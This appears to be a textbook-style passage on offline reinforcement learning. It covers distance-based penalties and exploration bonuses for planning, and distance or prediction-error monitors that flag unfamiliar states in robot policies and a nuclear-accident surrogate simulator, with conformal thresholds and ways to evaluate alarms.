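These methods separate unfamiliarity from danger more clearly than PI-SRL does, but the user has to specify which states are unsafe, and the agent needs a model that can predict the backup controller's behaviour several steps ahead. PI-SRL needs only a backup controller, a distance measure and a memory of past states, so it can be used without such a model.

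## Planning with penalties and bonuses for distance

A backup controller takes over once the agent is in an unfamiliar state, but an agent that plans ahead can use distance earlier, when it decides which states to head for. It should usually subtract a penalty from the value of distant states if it can no longer collect data, but it often does better to add a bonus if it is still exploring.

### Why planning favours overestimates

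Suppose ten actions are all worth 8. The log contains plenty of data on nine of them, so the agent's estimates of their values have random errors with a standard deviation of only 0.5. It contains very little data on the tenth, so the standard deviation there is 5. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will choose the tenth about 44% of the time, and in those cases its estimate will be about 4.5 too high on average. This happens even though each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, because the agent is more likely to pick an action when its estimate is too high.

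The Bellman equation then passes the overestimate back to earlier states. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 4.5 adds 4.1 to the value of a state ten steps earlier, so the agent may plan a whole route to reach the overestimated action. An agent that is still collecting data would try the action, get less than it expected and correct the estimate. Wanjari (2026) points out in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* that this correction never happens in *offline* reinforcement learning, where the agent learns only from a fixed log.

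The usual remedy is to plan with the reward $r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$, where $u$ measures uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this general form. The simplest choice for $u$ is the distance to the nearest evidence, with a penalty of $C$ per unit of distance.

Suppose one action has an estimated value of 10, based on evidence at distance 3, and another has an estimated value of 8, based on evidence at distance 0.5. With a penalty of $C$ per unit of distance, their values become $10 - 3C$ and $8 - 0.5C$. At $C = 0.5$, the agent still prefers the first action, by 8.5 to 7.75. At $C = 0.8$, both are worth 7.6, and at any higher $C$ the agent prefers the second.

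A natural choice for $C$ is the Lipschitz constant $L$ of the true values. If the evidence is accurate, the first action is worth at least $10 - 3L$ and the second at least $8 - 0.5L$, so setting $C = L$ makes the agent choose the action with the higher guaranteed value. In practice $L$ is rarely known, so users have to tune $C$.

### DeepAveragers

Shrestha, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *DeepAveragers*, built a complete planning method around this cost. Like KBRL, it turns the log into a finite model whose states are the recorded end states. There is no compression, so the distances run to recorded transitions and not to a few representative states. For a state $s$ and action $a$, the agent finds the $k$ recorded transitions with the same action whose start states are closest to $s$. Call this set $N(s,a)$. The model's reward and transition probabilities are

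$$\tilde R(s,a) = \frac1k \sum_{i\in N(s,a)} \big[r_i - C\,d(s,s_i)\big], \qquad \tilde T(s'\,|\,s,a) = \frac{\text{number of } i \in N(s,a) \text{ with } s'_i = s'}{k}.$$

The agent solves this model by value iteration. It can then evaluate an action in any new state by looking one step ahead:

$$\tilde Q(s,a) = \frac1k \sum_{i\in N(s,a)} \big[r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} \tilde Q(s'_i,a') - C\,d(s,s_i)\big].$$

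In the toy problem with four transitions, KBRL gave state 5.0 a value of 9.97, although the nearest recorded start was 4.1 away. With $k = 1$ and $C = 1$, DeepAveragers subtracts that distance as a penalty and gives the state a value of $10 - 4.1 = 5.9$, restoring the information about distance that KBRL lost by normalising the weights.

The penalty is part of the reward, so it also adds up along a route. A plan that stays at distance 0.1 from the data forever loses a total of $0.1\,C/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 for $C = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, while a single jump of distance 3 loses only 3. The agent may therefore accept one poorly supported step to reach a well-covered region.

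Shrestha and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the value of the resulting policy $\tilde\pi$ in the real environment satisfies

$$V^{\tilde\pi} \ge V^* - \frac{2\big(L\,\bar d_{\max} + Q_{\max}\,\epsilon\big)}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2k}\ln\frac{2M}{\delta}}.$$

Here $\bar d_{\max}$ is the largest average distance from any state and action to its $k$ neighbours, $Q_{\max}$ is the largest predicted value, and $M$ is the number of different neighbour sets that the log allows. $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the values from taking one real step and then using the model's values. The first term is the loss from distance and the second is the loss from noisy samples. Using more neighbours shrinks the second but increases the first. Unlike the compression bounds for KBSF, this bound compares the agent with the best possible policy and also covers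 estimation error.

But it is just as loose. For 100,000 transitions with four state variables, $k = 5$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the noise term alone is about 400 times $Q_{\max}$, ignoring constant factors. $L$ may also be infinite, because an average over nearest neighbours jumps whenever one neighbour replaces another. Only noise in the movements smooths out those jumps.

The theorem also does not show that a penalty helps, because $C$ enters it only through $L$, so evidence for the penalty has to come from experiments. The published proof also requires $C \le L$. For larger $C$, $L + C$ should replace $2L$, so the guarantee gets weaker as $C$ increases.

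### Too little cost and too much

The clearest experiment uses *CartPole*, another pole-balancing task. Shrestha and colleagues made three logs of 100,000 transitions: one from random policies, one from a well-trained policy and one from a mixture. They varied $C$ from zero to a million.

With $C = 0$, the policies were extremely poor for all three logs, even though the task is easy and the logs are large. With a very large $C$, the agent stayed as close as possible to recorded transitions, regardless of their reward. This worked for the log from the well-trained policy, where nearly every recorded action is good, but failed for the other two. Between these extremes, the exact value of $C$ made little difference. Logs of 10,000 transitions gave the same pattern.

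Shrestha and colleagues suggest setting $C$, the penalty per unit of distance, to the same order of magnitude as the rewards. This is a reasonable start, but it ignores the unit of distance. If a new encoding doubles every distance, it also doubles the penalty, so $C$ should be halved.

They also tested the method on eight Atari games, measuring distance between the internal vectors of networks trained on the same log. With 2.5 million transitions, planning did at least as well as the network's own policy in every case but one. For each result they tried six settings of the method in the game and kept the best, so the agent was not learning purely offline. With smaller logs and a single preset configuration, planning on the vectors of one network did clearly worse than that network's own policy in three games. They ran the comparison with $C = 0$ only on CartPole, so the Atari scores don't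 show how much the distance penalty contributed.

An explicit model is easy to change after it has been learned. In a simulated 3D room, an agent that had learned from 25,000 random steps scored 0.98 out of 1 for reaching a box. Shrestha and colleagues then disabled its left turns by attaching a huge penalty to them and solved the model again, and the agent still scored 0.96.

Another room had a short route between cones, with a reward of −10 for touching one, and a longer route without cones. The agent usually took the short route and averaged 0.42. When the researchers added a 10% chance of a random action at every step of the model, the agent took the long route and averaged 0.72. A penalty for distance cannot steer the agent to the long route if the log covers both routes well, because the states near the cones are then familiar despite being dangerous.

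### Distance or disagreement between networks

Most offline methods that plan with a neural network measure uncertainty with an *ensemble* instead of distance. They train several networks, each with different random starting weights, to predict the next state. The networks tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree elsewhere. *UNIQ* (2026) argues that this disagreement is a reliable signal on unfamiliar inputs, but notes that its scale depends on the task, so it needs calibration just as distance does.

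Ensembles can fail when all the networks make the same mistake. Some ensemble penalties also depend on how much noise the networks predict, which deters the agent from states that are random but well known. *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (2025) therefore argues for directly measuring how much data lie nearby.

*SUMO* (Qiao, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) made the most direct comparison between distance and network disagreement as estimates of prediction error. SUMO joins the state, action and predicted next state of each imagined transition into one vector. The penalty is the logarithm of one plus the distance from this vector to the nearest recorded transition. Qiao, Lyu and colleagues generated 10,000 imagined transitions for each of 15 logs from simulated running and hopping robots, then replayed the same states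 and actions in the real simulator to measure the prediction error. The rank correlation with this error averaged 0.83 for SUMO and 0.71 for the largest disagreement between two networks.

Including the predicted next state makes distance a better guide than the ensemble's disagreement. On six of the logs, Qiao and colleagues also measured distance on the state and action alone, as DeepAveragers does, and the correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.63. Disagreement did slightly better than that, averaging 0.70 on the same six logs. The next state helps because a prediction far from the data is easy to spot.

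They then replaced the uncertainty measure in four existing methods and left the rest unchanged. A score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to an expert.

| Method | Average score with ensemble | Average score with SUMO | Logs on which SUMO did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | 59.7 | 69.3 | 11 of 15 |
| Adapted MOReL | 72.2 | 80.3 | 10 of 15 |
| MOReL | 70.7 | 75.1 | 10 of 15 |
| MOBILE | 85.6 | 88.2 | 9 of 15 |

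The gain is smallest for the strongest method. Searching for neighbours also gets slower as the log grows, and Qiao and colleagues call this the method's main limitation.

A sequence of imagined steps can be impossible even if each step is plausible. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *In-Distribution Imagination for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use a network to encode short stretches of several transitions as vectors, and measure distance between those. If the average distance to the nearest recorded stretches exceeds a threshold, the agent discards the latest step and stops imagining. On the HalfCheetah running task, this distance had a correlation of 0.94 with the accumulated prediction error, compared with 0.31 for ensemble disagreement. Part of that gap may come from averaging, since both distance and error rise steadily over the ten imagined steps. The gap was smaller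 when the two signals were tested on identifying high-error cases, with an AUROC of 0.91 for distance and 0.63 for ensemble disagreement.

With a tenth of the usual data, stopping by distance raised the HalfCheetah score from about 67 to 88. That is close to the 93 that the same learner reached with the full log and no imagined data. Stopping by distance also beat stopping by disagreement on all three robots in the study.

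Wanjari's method, Geo-IQL, uses only recorded transitions. It lowers each transition's reward according to its average distance from its ten nearest neighbours, except for the 30% with the smallest distances. The penalties never change, so the program computes them once before training. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the score rose from 80 to 99 with the penalty, but there were only five training runs, and the scores without the penalty varied by about 22 points between them. On two other robots, the penalty made almost no difference.

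Wanjari also proves that subtracting $\lambda$ times the distance gives a value no higher than the true one if

$$\lambda \ge \hat L + L^* + \frac{\varepsilon}{d_{\min}},$$

where $\hat L$ and $L^*$ are the Lipschitz constants of the learned and true values, $\varepsilon$ is the largest error on recorded data and $d_{\min}$ is the smallest distance to the data. The learned slope appears because a network extrapolates instead of copying its neighbour's value. The proof does not extend to the recorded transitions themselves, where the distance is zero and an error of $\varepsilon$ remains. But those are the only transitions that Geo-IQL penalises, so the theorem supports distance penalties in general more than it supports this algorithm.

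On hospital records of sepsis patients, Geo-IQL matched the clinicians' final decisions 86% of the time, compared with 75% without the penalty. Its estimated improvement over the clinicians is calculated from its own learned values, so it isn't evidence that patients would do better.

Distance and disagreement penalties can also be combined. In *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization*, Tumay, Huang and colleagues (2026) penalise imagined transitions that land where the recorded data are sparse, using five ways of estimating the density. They removed about a quarter of the samples from three robot logs and added their penalty to MOBILE, which already penalises disagreement. The score rose from 95 to 113 on Hopper, and by about 2 points on the other two robots with the best density estimator.

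Estimators that were better at recognising unfamiliar data did not always produce better policies. On Hopper, the policy trained with the best estimator scored 95.5, while the policy trained with one of the worst scored 113. Tumay and colleagues suspect that the poor estimator gave nearly every imagined transition the maximum penalty. Such a penalty gives almost no information about where the data are, but it makes imagined outcomes look worse than recorded ones, which can be enough when the imagined ones are unreliable.

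### When a penalty locks the agent in

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) questions whether offline agents need penalties at all. In its simplest example, an agent chooses between two arms, and the log contains only pulls of the first, which pays out half the time. With a large enough penalty, the agent pulls the first arm forever, even if the second always pays. An agent that plans for the highest average reward over plausible models, and remembers the results of its pulls once it is in use, tries the second arm for a while and then keeps pulling whichever arm pays more.

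Suppose an agent has 100 pulls, uses ten to try the unseen arm, and then stays with the better arm. If the unseen arm gives a reward 90% of the time, the agent collects about 90 rewards instead of the 50 it would get from the familiar arm. If the unseen arm gives a reward 10% of the time, the agent collects about 46. A cautious agent that never tries the unseen arm therefore misses about 40 rewards in the first case and avoids losing about 4 in the second.

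On twelve logs from simulated robots, their agent averaged 80.1 without a penalty, compared with 83.6 for the best rival and 81.5 for MOBILE with SUMO. Adding a small ensemble penalty to their agent barely changed its average score, but a large one cut it to 57.4. Results varied widely by task, and on one Hopper log a penalty nearly doubled the score, from 54 to 106.

The agent still uses uncertainty to stop imagining when the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the log. This often allows hundreds of imagined steps, whereas Kim and Sreenath's agents stopped after about four to six. A stricter threshold, which ended the imagined routes much sooner, reduced the average score from 80.1 to 22.5. With short routes, the agent relies more on its stored value for the last imagined state, and without a penalty that value can be far too high. Short routes work for Kim and Sreenath's agents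 because their learner also keeps its actions close to the recorded ones.

### A bonus for sparse data

An agent that is still collecting data can replace the penalty for distance with a bonus. *Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning: A Finite-Time Analysis* (Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) presents Kernel-UCBVI, which deliberately overestimates the value of unfamiliar actions and takes the action with the highest estimate. Either the action is good, or the agent gets data that lower the estimate.

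The algorithm runs for $K$ attempts of $H$ steps, with rewards between 0 and 1. It begins with a *generalised count*, which adds up kernel weights over past visits:

$$n(s,a) = \beta + \sum_i g\!\left(\frac{d\big((s,a),(s_i,a_i)\big)}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\beta$ is a small positive constant. With a Gaussian kernel of width $\sigma = 0.1$, visits at distances 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3 count as 0.88, 0.61 and 0.01 of a visit. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bonus is

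$$B(s,a) \approx \frac{H}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}} + \frac{\beta H}{n(s,a)} + L\sigma .$$

The first term allows for noise in the samples, and the third allows for bias from averaging over neighbours about $\sigma$ away. The second is needed because the algorithm divides each weight by $n(s,a)$, which includes $\beta$, so the weights sum to less than 1. Far from all data, the weights fade to zero, which avoids KBRL's problem with normalised weights. With $H = 10$ and $\beta = 1$, the first two terms add up to 20 where there are no data and 1.1 where the count is 100.

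The agent computes these optimistic values $\tilde Q$ only for states and actions it has tried. For any other pair it uses

$$Q(s,a) = \min_i \Big[\tilde Q(s_i,a_i) + L\,d\big((s,a),(s_i,a_i)\big)\Big],$$

and it caps the resulting state values at the largest reward still obtainable. This is the bonus for distance itself. Suppose $L = 4$ and the agent has tried one pair with an optimistic value of 6 at distance 0.5, and another with a value of 5 at distance 1. These allow values of up to 8 and 9, so the estimate is 8.

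*Regret* is the total reward the agent loses while learning, compared with the best policy. Kernel-UCBVI's regret depends on how many neighbourhoods it must learn about. If covering the space takes on the order of $1/\sigma^m$ neighbourhoods of radius $\sigma$, then $m$ is the *covering dimension*. For the mountain car it is 2, because the three separate actions only multiply the number of neighbourhoods by three. Balancing the bias $L\sigma$ against the number of neighbourhoods gives a regret of order $H^3K^{2m/(2m+1)}$ for $m \ge 1$.

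The average loss per attempt therefore shrinks very slowly when $m$ is large. Ignoring logarithms, halving it takes this many times as many attempts:

| Covering dimension | Kernel-UCBVI's guarantee | Lower limit for any algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 32 | 16 |
| 8 | 131,072 | 1,024 |

Some methods that learn values without a model reach the lower bound. Domingues and colleagues attribute the gap to the need to learn a whole model, though they note that model-based methods often do better in practice. Kernel-UCBVI also requires the distance and the Lipschitz constants in advance.

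### When to avoid distant states and when to seek them

If the Lipschitz constant is $L$, subtracting $L$ times the distance gives the lowest value an action could have, and adding it gives the highest. A planner with a fixed log uses the lowest value, and an explorer uses the highest. Shrestha and colleagues point out that an earlier model similar to theirs added bonuses where theirs subtracts penalties.

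The choice between a penalty and a bonus depends on whether the agent can learn from a visit, has time to use what it learns, and can survive a mistake. Suppose a familiar action is worth 10, and an unfamiliar one has a 5% chance of being worth 12 and is otherwise worth 8. Trying the unfamiliar action once loses 1.8 on average compared with the familiar one. There is a 5% chance that the agent then gains 2 on every later attempt, so the expected benefit is 0.1 per later attempt. The trial is worthwhile if 99 attempts remain, because the expected benefit is 9.9, but not if only nine remain, because 0.9 is less than the 1.8 lost.

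If the trial also has a 1% chance of wrecking a robot worth 1,000, the expected loss from that risk is 10, so the agent should not try the action even with 99 attempts left. Kernel-UCBVI's guarantee does not cover such cases, because it applies when every attempt starts afresh and no reward is below zero, so a mistake can lose at most $H$. An agent could explore with a bonus in a simulator, then switch to a penalty or a backup controller on the real robot.

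### One close sample can still mislead

Distance is also a poor measure of how many samples support an estimate. Ni and colleagues cite a standard result that the error in the recorded outcome frequencies shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ for a state and action with $n$ visits. For example, one action might have a single sample at distance 0.01 and four more at distance 0.5, while another has 100 samples at distance 0.1. Suppose each sample has noise with a standard deviation of 5 and the value changes by at most 10 per unit of distance. Copying the first action's closest sample then gives a typical noise error of 5 and a distance error of at most 0.1. Averaging the second action's 100 samples gives a typical noise error of 0.5 and a distance error of at most 1.

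The measures in this section disagree about which action has the better support:

| Measure | One sample at 0.01, four at 0.5 | 100 samples at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest sample | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Average distance to the five nearest | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| The same, weighted by inverse distance | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Sum of Gaussian kernel weights, width 0.1 | 1.0 | 61 |

The first action has the smaller nearest distance, so a penalty based on that distance would not stop the planner from choosing an action because of one lucky sample. Averaging over five neighbours corrects this, because a lone sample has distant neighbours. But Shrestha and colleagues ran a version of DeepAveragers that weights neighbours by inverse distance. In this example, that gives the lone sample 93% of the weight, and its action again gets the smaller penalty. They found that the weighting hardly affected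 CartPole scores, but CartPole's movements involve no chance, so a single sample there is much more trustworthy than in a noisy task.

The kernel sum ranks the two actions correctly, but it can't fully replace distance. At width 0.1, a sample at distance 0.5 and one at distance 5 both add almost nothing to the sum, although the first is far more informative if values change slowly. Kernel-UCBVI uses the kernel sum to set the bonus at visited pairs and distance to extend it to new ones.

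A count can also give older visits less weight. *A Kernel-Based Approach to Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning in Metric Spaces* (2020), by the same group as Kernel-UCBVI, does this to handle environments that change over time. If a visit's weight falls by 1% per attempt, a visit from 100 attempts ago counts as 0.37 of a visit. As the weight falls, the bonus at the visited state slowly rises again and eventually draws the agent back to check. A bonus for distance alone would never send the agent back, because the distance to the old visit stays at zero.

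## Monitoring neural policies: setting the alarm and testing it

Many agents choose their actions with a neural network and store no representative states at all. A separate program can still store some and use them to check whether the network is in familiar territory. At every step, this monitor does the following:

1. It encodes the current state as a vector, often with part of the policy's own network.
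2. It finds the nearest representative and records the distance.
3. It averages the distance over the last few steps.
4. It compares the average with a threshold.
5. If the average is above the threshold, it stops the robot, alerts a person or calls a backup controller.

The same program can monitor a learned simulator, a network that predicts how a system will develop. In that case, the response to an alarm may be to discard the prediction and run a slower, trusted simulation.

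In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested a monitor of this kind on robot arms that had learned from human demonstrations. They compressed the vectors that the policy's image encoder produced for the demonstrations, using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. They then grouped the compressed vectors into 64 clusters with k-means. The warning signal is the distance from the current vector to the nearest cluster centre.

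Averaging the distance over several steps prevents false alarms from single odd readings, but it delays real alarms. Suppose the distance is usually 0.1 and the threshold is 0.3. A single reading of 0.5 raises a ten-step average only to 0.14. If the distance jumps to 0.5 and stays there, the ten-step average passes the threshold after six steps, while a 40-step average takes 21.

### Setting the threshold with held-out episodes

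PI-SRL sets its threshold to the average distance that the backup controller covers in one step, which says nothing about how often the alarm will sound. Held-out data provide that link. The user runs the policy for, say, 200 successful episodes and reduces each one to a single score, such as its largest smoothed distance. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the score at position

$$\lceil (200+1)(1-0.05) \rceil = \lceil 190.95 \rceil = 191$$

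when the scores are in increasing order. The monitor raises an alarm if a new episode's score exceeds this 191st smallest score.

The guarantee requires the 200 old scores and the new one to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 201 ranks. It exceeds the threshold only if it is among the top ten, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 10/201, or just under 5%. This bound holds for any distance and any distribution of scores. The technique is the simplest form of *conformal prediction*.

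The 200 episodes must be separate from the data that supplied the representatives. A representative is at distance zero from itself, and its neighbours in the training data are usually close too. A threshold based on those distances would be too low and cause many false alarms.

The 5% false-alarm rate is also an average over all the sets of 200 episodes the user might have collected. If the episodes are independent, about 45% of such sets give a threshold whose actual false-alarm rate is above 5%. Using the 195th smallest score as the threshold instead reduces that share to about 6%, but more failures go undetected.

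*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule of this kind to monitor vision-language-action models, which are large networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The alarm threshold has to meet two targets with 90% confidence, one for false alarms and one for failures caught in time. If no threshold meets both, the method returns none, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 test runs, depending on the targets. When the method did return a threshold, it met both targets on familiar tasks. An ordinary conformal threshold met the false-alarm target in only 57% to 71% of runs, roughly as expected from a guarantee that holds on average.

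Limiting false alarms does not guarantee that the alarm detects anything. A monitor that scored states at random would have the same 5% false-alarm rate.

### Correlated steps and changed policies

Calibrating on single time steps yields hundreds of scores per episode, but those scores are not independent. Neighbouring steps are similar, and two successive ten-step averages share nine of their ten distances. Two hundred scores from two episodes may therefore contain little more information than two independent scores.

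A false-alarm rate per step also differs from a rate per episode. If each of 100 steps had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 99.4% of successful episodes would include at least one. Correlated alarms cluster in fewer episodes, but then the user can't tell from the per-step rate how many episodes they affect. Scoring whole episodes avoids both problems.

Changing the policy also weakens the guarantee. After further training, the policy may take a new route on which every state is farther from the representatives. Its scores are then no longer exchangeable with the old ones, and the monitor may flag every run even if the policy has improved. The user should collect new held-out episodes after each change.

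A new environment has the same effect. Xu and colleagues kept the thresholds from the usual setting and tested robots with a crumpled towel, or with a towel in a colour absent from the training data. Most detectors did worse, and some flagged nearly every attempt, including successful ones. Thresholds from successful attempts in the new setting helped, but those attempts are hard to collect if the robot usually fails there. Podolinsky and colleagues found that an ordinary conformal threshold met its false-alarm target in at most 21% of runs on unfamiliar tasks. Their stricter rule met the target in 40% to 86% of the runs in which it returned a threshold.

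Even with the same policy and environment, a single threshold may suit some stages of a task better than others. A half-folded towel can take many more shapes than a flat one, so distances in the middle of the task may be large even when the attempt is going well. Xu and colleagues therefore use a threshold that varies with time. At each time step, it equals the mean score plus a margin, both calculated from successful attempts. This makes the monitor more sensitive during predictable stages. The drawback is that the monitor compares a slow but successful attempt with the threshold for a later stage.

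### Prediction error as an alternative signal

The same threshold rule works with any score. *Trust Guided Decision Transformer* (Gautam, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the error in predicting the next state. A Decision Transformer is a neural policy that chooses each action from a record of recent steps, up to 20 in this paper. In a long episode, that record increasingly reflects the policy's own earlier choices and may stop resembling anything in the training data.

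Gautam and colleagues train the network to also predict the next state. They average the squared prediction error over the last ten steps and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the same average on held-out recordings. They claim no formal guarantee because the averages overlap in time, the policy's earlier actions determine which states it reaches, and those actions differ from the ones in the recordings.

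When the error is high, the agent shortens the record. It runs the network on the last 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps, which gives up to four different actions. It discards the record lengths whose recent error is above the threshold, and a separate value network picks the best of the actions from the remaining lengths. If no lengths remain, the agent uses only the latest step.

They compared this rule with simpler ones on a simulated maze, using the same trained networks throughout:

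| Rule | Score | Steps with error above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Always use 20 steps | 56.3 | 30.1% |
| Use only the latest step after an alarm | 58.2 | 11.5% |
| Pick the action with the highest value | 60.1 | 28.7% |
| Discard unreliable lengths, then pick by value | 68.6 | 8.6% |

The results in the last column partly follow from the design, because the rule selects for low error, so the higher score is better evidence that the signal is useful. Gains were smaller on most other tasks, and on a few, picking by value alone did slightly better. Averaging over 5 or 10 steps worked best, because a two-step average reacted to isolated errors and a 40-step average reacted too late.

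Prediction error and distance detect different problems. Suppose the mountain car's engine loses half its power while the car is on the valley floor. The predicted next speed is then off by 0.0005, or 0.0036 after rescaling, and an accurate model can detect this after one step. The distance to the valley-floor representative doesn't reveal the fault, because the car is often in that state. This may be why prediction error did better than kernel density in Mittag and colleagues' LunarLander tests, where the faults included a stuck engine. *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026) uses a similar signal for a robot arm, the gap between the predicted and measured force at its tip.

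In an unvisited part of the valley, a model that has learned the physics may predict the next state perfectly, even though the agent has no data on which action is best there. Only distance would give a warning in this case. Prediction error can also be large in well-known states if the environment is random, as with a helicopter in gusty wind.

The two signals also differ in timing. The monitor can measure distance before the agent acts, but it can compute the prediction error only after the next state arrives, which may be too late to keep a car at a cliff edge from going over.

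### Measuring how well an alarm works

A tester first needs to know the true errors. For predicted values, the tester can start many simulated runs from the same state and compare their average reward with the prediction. *Rank correlation* measures whether states with larger distances also tend to have larger errors. It is 1 if distance and error put the states in the same order and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation can be high even if error is not proportional to distance. But a high correlation can come mainly from differences among harmless states, so distance may still be a poor guide to the worst ones.

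A second test measures how many failures the alarm detects at each false-alarm rate. AUROC summarises this over all thresholds, including impractical ones. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore consider only false-alarm rates up to 40%.

AUROC also usually doesn't depend on when the alarm sounds. An alarm just after a robot has dropped a glass counts as a success, though it is too late to help. Podolinsky and colleagues label the moment of each failure and count an alarm as a detection only if it sounds by then. The *lead time*, the interval between the alarm and the failure, must be longer than the response takes. A one-second warning is too short for a car that needs two seconds to stop. Lead times are comparable only at the same false-alarm rate, since a monitor that raises an alarm at the start of every episode has the longest lead time possible.

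Episode length can also distort these tests. If failed attempts run until a time limit while successful ones stop early, the failed ones have more steps in which to reach a large maximum distance, so even a meaningless score would seem to detect failures.

The share of alarms that are correct depends strongly on how common failures are. Suppose 1% of states are bad, and the alarm detects 90% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Out of 10,000 states:

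| | Bad states | Good states | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No alarm | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are correct. In general, if a share $\pi$ of states is bad, the detection rate is $\beta$ and the false-alarm rate is $\alpha$, the share of correct alarms is

$$\frac{\pi\beta}{\pi\beta + (1-\pi)\alpha}.$$

Test sets often make alarms look more reliable than they would be in use. *SAFE* (2025) presents a failure detector for robots, and one of its tests uses 30 successful and 30 failed real-robot attempts at each task. If half the cases were failures, as in that test, the same alarm would be correct 95% of the time.

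For half the alarms to be correct when only 1% of states are bad, the false-alarm rate has to fall to about 0.9%. With 200 held-out scores, the threshold would then be the highest score, which could come from a single odd episode. Whether it is acceptable for only 15% of alarms to be correct depends on what an alarm triggers. The 495 false alarms may be fine if each one only slows the system down, but probably not if each one calls a person.

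### Screening a simulator of nuclear accidents

*Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (Jeong, Khanal and colleagues, 2026) uses distance to decide when to trust a learned simulator. The simulator is a neural network that imitates MAAP, an established program for simulating severe accidents in nuclear power plants. It predicts ten quantities, such as pressures, temperatures and water levels, in 15-minute steps over 72 hours. Each prediction becomes part of the input for the next, so errors can build up.

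The network does not choose actions. Its inputs include the times when pumps stop and operators intervene, taken from the original simulation. The study therefore tests whether distance identifies bad predictions, but not whether it can give a timely warning when a policy is choosing actions.

The researchers trained the network on 9,900 simulated accidents and tested it on another 1,100. For each predicted accident, they calculated every predicted state's Mahalanobis distance from the mean of the training data, which serves as the only representative, and averaged the distances over the 279 predicted steps. They counted a prediction as a failure if its squared error was larger than that of always guessing each quantity's average. Of the 1,100 test predictions, 35 failed.

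The average distance had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the prediction error and an AUROC of 0.895 for detecting failures. For an earlier version of the network, nearest-neighbour distance had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the error, compared with 0.70 for Mahalanobis distance measured along the true course of each accident. This suggests that several representatives would work better than a single mean.

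To set a threshold, they divided the test cases into two halves of 550. They took the 40th percentile of the distances in the first half, which was 2.25, and applied it to the second:

| Second half | Cases | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 202 | 0 |
| Sent to MAAP | 348 | 18 |

No accepted prediction failed, either in this network or in three other versions trained from different random starting weights. Two looser thresholds let through five to eight failures in each version. Jeong and colleagues chose the 40% level by comparing several options on these same accidents, so the result needs confirmation on new accidents. Even with no failures in 202 cases, the true failure rate among accepted predictions could be as high as about 1.5%.

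This safety comes with many false alarms. The threshold rejected 330 of the 532 predictions that had not failed (62%), and only about 5% of its alarms were correct. This may be acceptable when a false alarm only uses extra computing time, but a robot that stopped this often would be useless.

A small distance did not guarantee an accurate prediction. The researchers also checked the highest temperature at the reactor core's exit, which matters for safety. A prediction failed this check if the peak was wrong by more than 100 kelvins, if it crossed a critical temperature more than an hour too early or too late, or if only the prediction or only MAAP crossed it. On average, 8.8% of accepted predictions failed the check, and distance hardly distinguished them from the accepted predictions that passed (AUROC 0.58).

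Jeong and colleagues give two reasons why a small distance cannot rule out a large error. A wrong prediction can stay close to the training data, for example by following the course of a different but familiar accident. Averaging can also hide a short departure from that data. If the distance is 8 for two and a half hours and 2 for the rest of the prediction, the average is 2.22, still below the threshold.

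### Tests on robot policies

Xu and colleagues compared the distance to the nearest of 64 centres with other signals that are also fitted only to successful attempts. One of these, *random network distillation*, trains a network to copy the outputs of a second network with fixed random weights. The copy is accurate only on familiar data, so a large gap between the two outputs suggests that an observation is unfamiliar. Another, logpZO, learns to turn familiar observations into standard Gaussian noise, and flags an observation as unfamiliar if the resulting vector is unusually long.

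The simulated tests covered four tasks, with and without a sudden 10-centimetre shift of the camera. The distance to the nearest centre was among the three most accurate of nine signals in 3 of 16 comparisons and never came first. Random network distillation was in the top three 10 times and logpZO 11 times. The gap was smaller on two real-robot tasks, where distance was in the top three in 7 of 12 comparisons, random network distillation in 8 and logpZO in 9. But these tests used only about 50 attempts each.

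Part of the problem may be the compression to 64 centres. *SAFE* also tested distances to the stored vectors themselves, on several vision-language-action models in simulation. The table shows the average AUROC for tasks that supplied training data and for new ones:

| Signal | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest stored vectors, by angle | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Nearest stored vectors, straight-line distance | 0.81 | 0.70 |
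| Mahalanobis distance | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Nearest cluster centre | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Random network distillation | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| logpZO | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Variance of ten sampled actions | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Small network trained to recognise failures | 0.81 | 0.78 |

Nearest-neighbour distance does about as well as the trained network on familiar tasks when all vectors are stored, and does much worse only when they are clustered. The trained network is better on new tasks. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) also found that a simple distance, Mahalanobis, performed as well on average as random network distillation and logpZO. It took 70 minutes to prepare, compared with 153 for random network distillation and 183 for logpZO.

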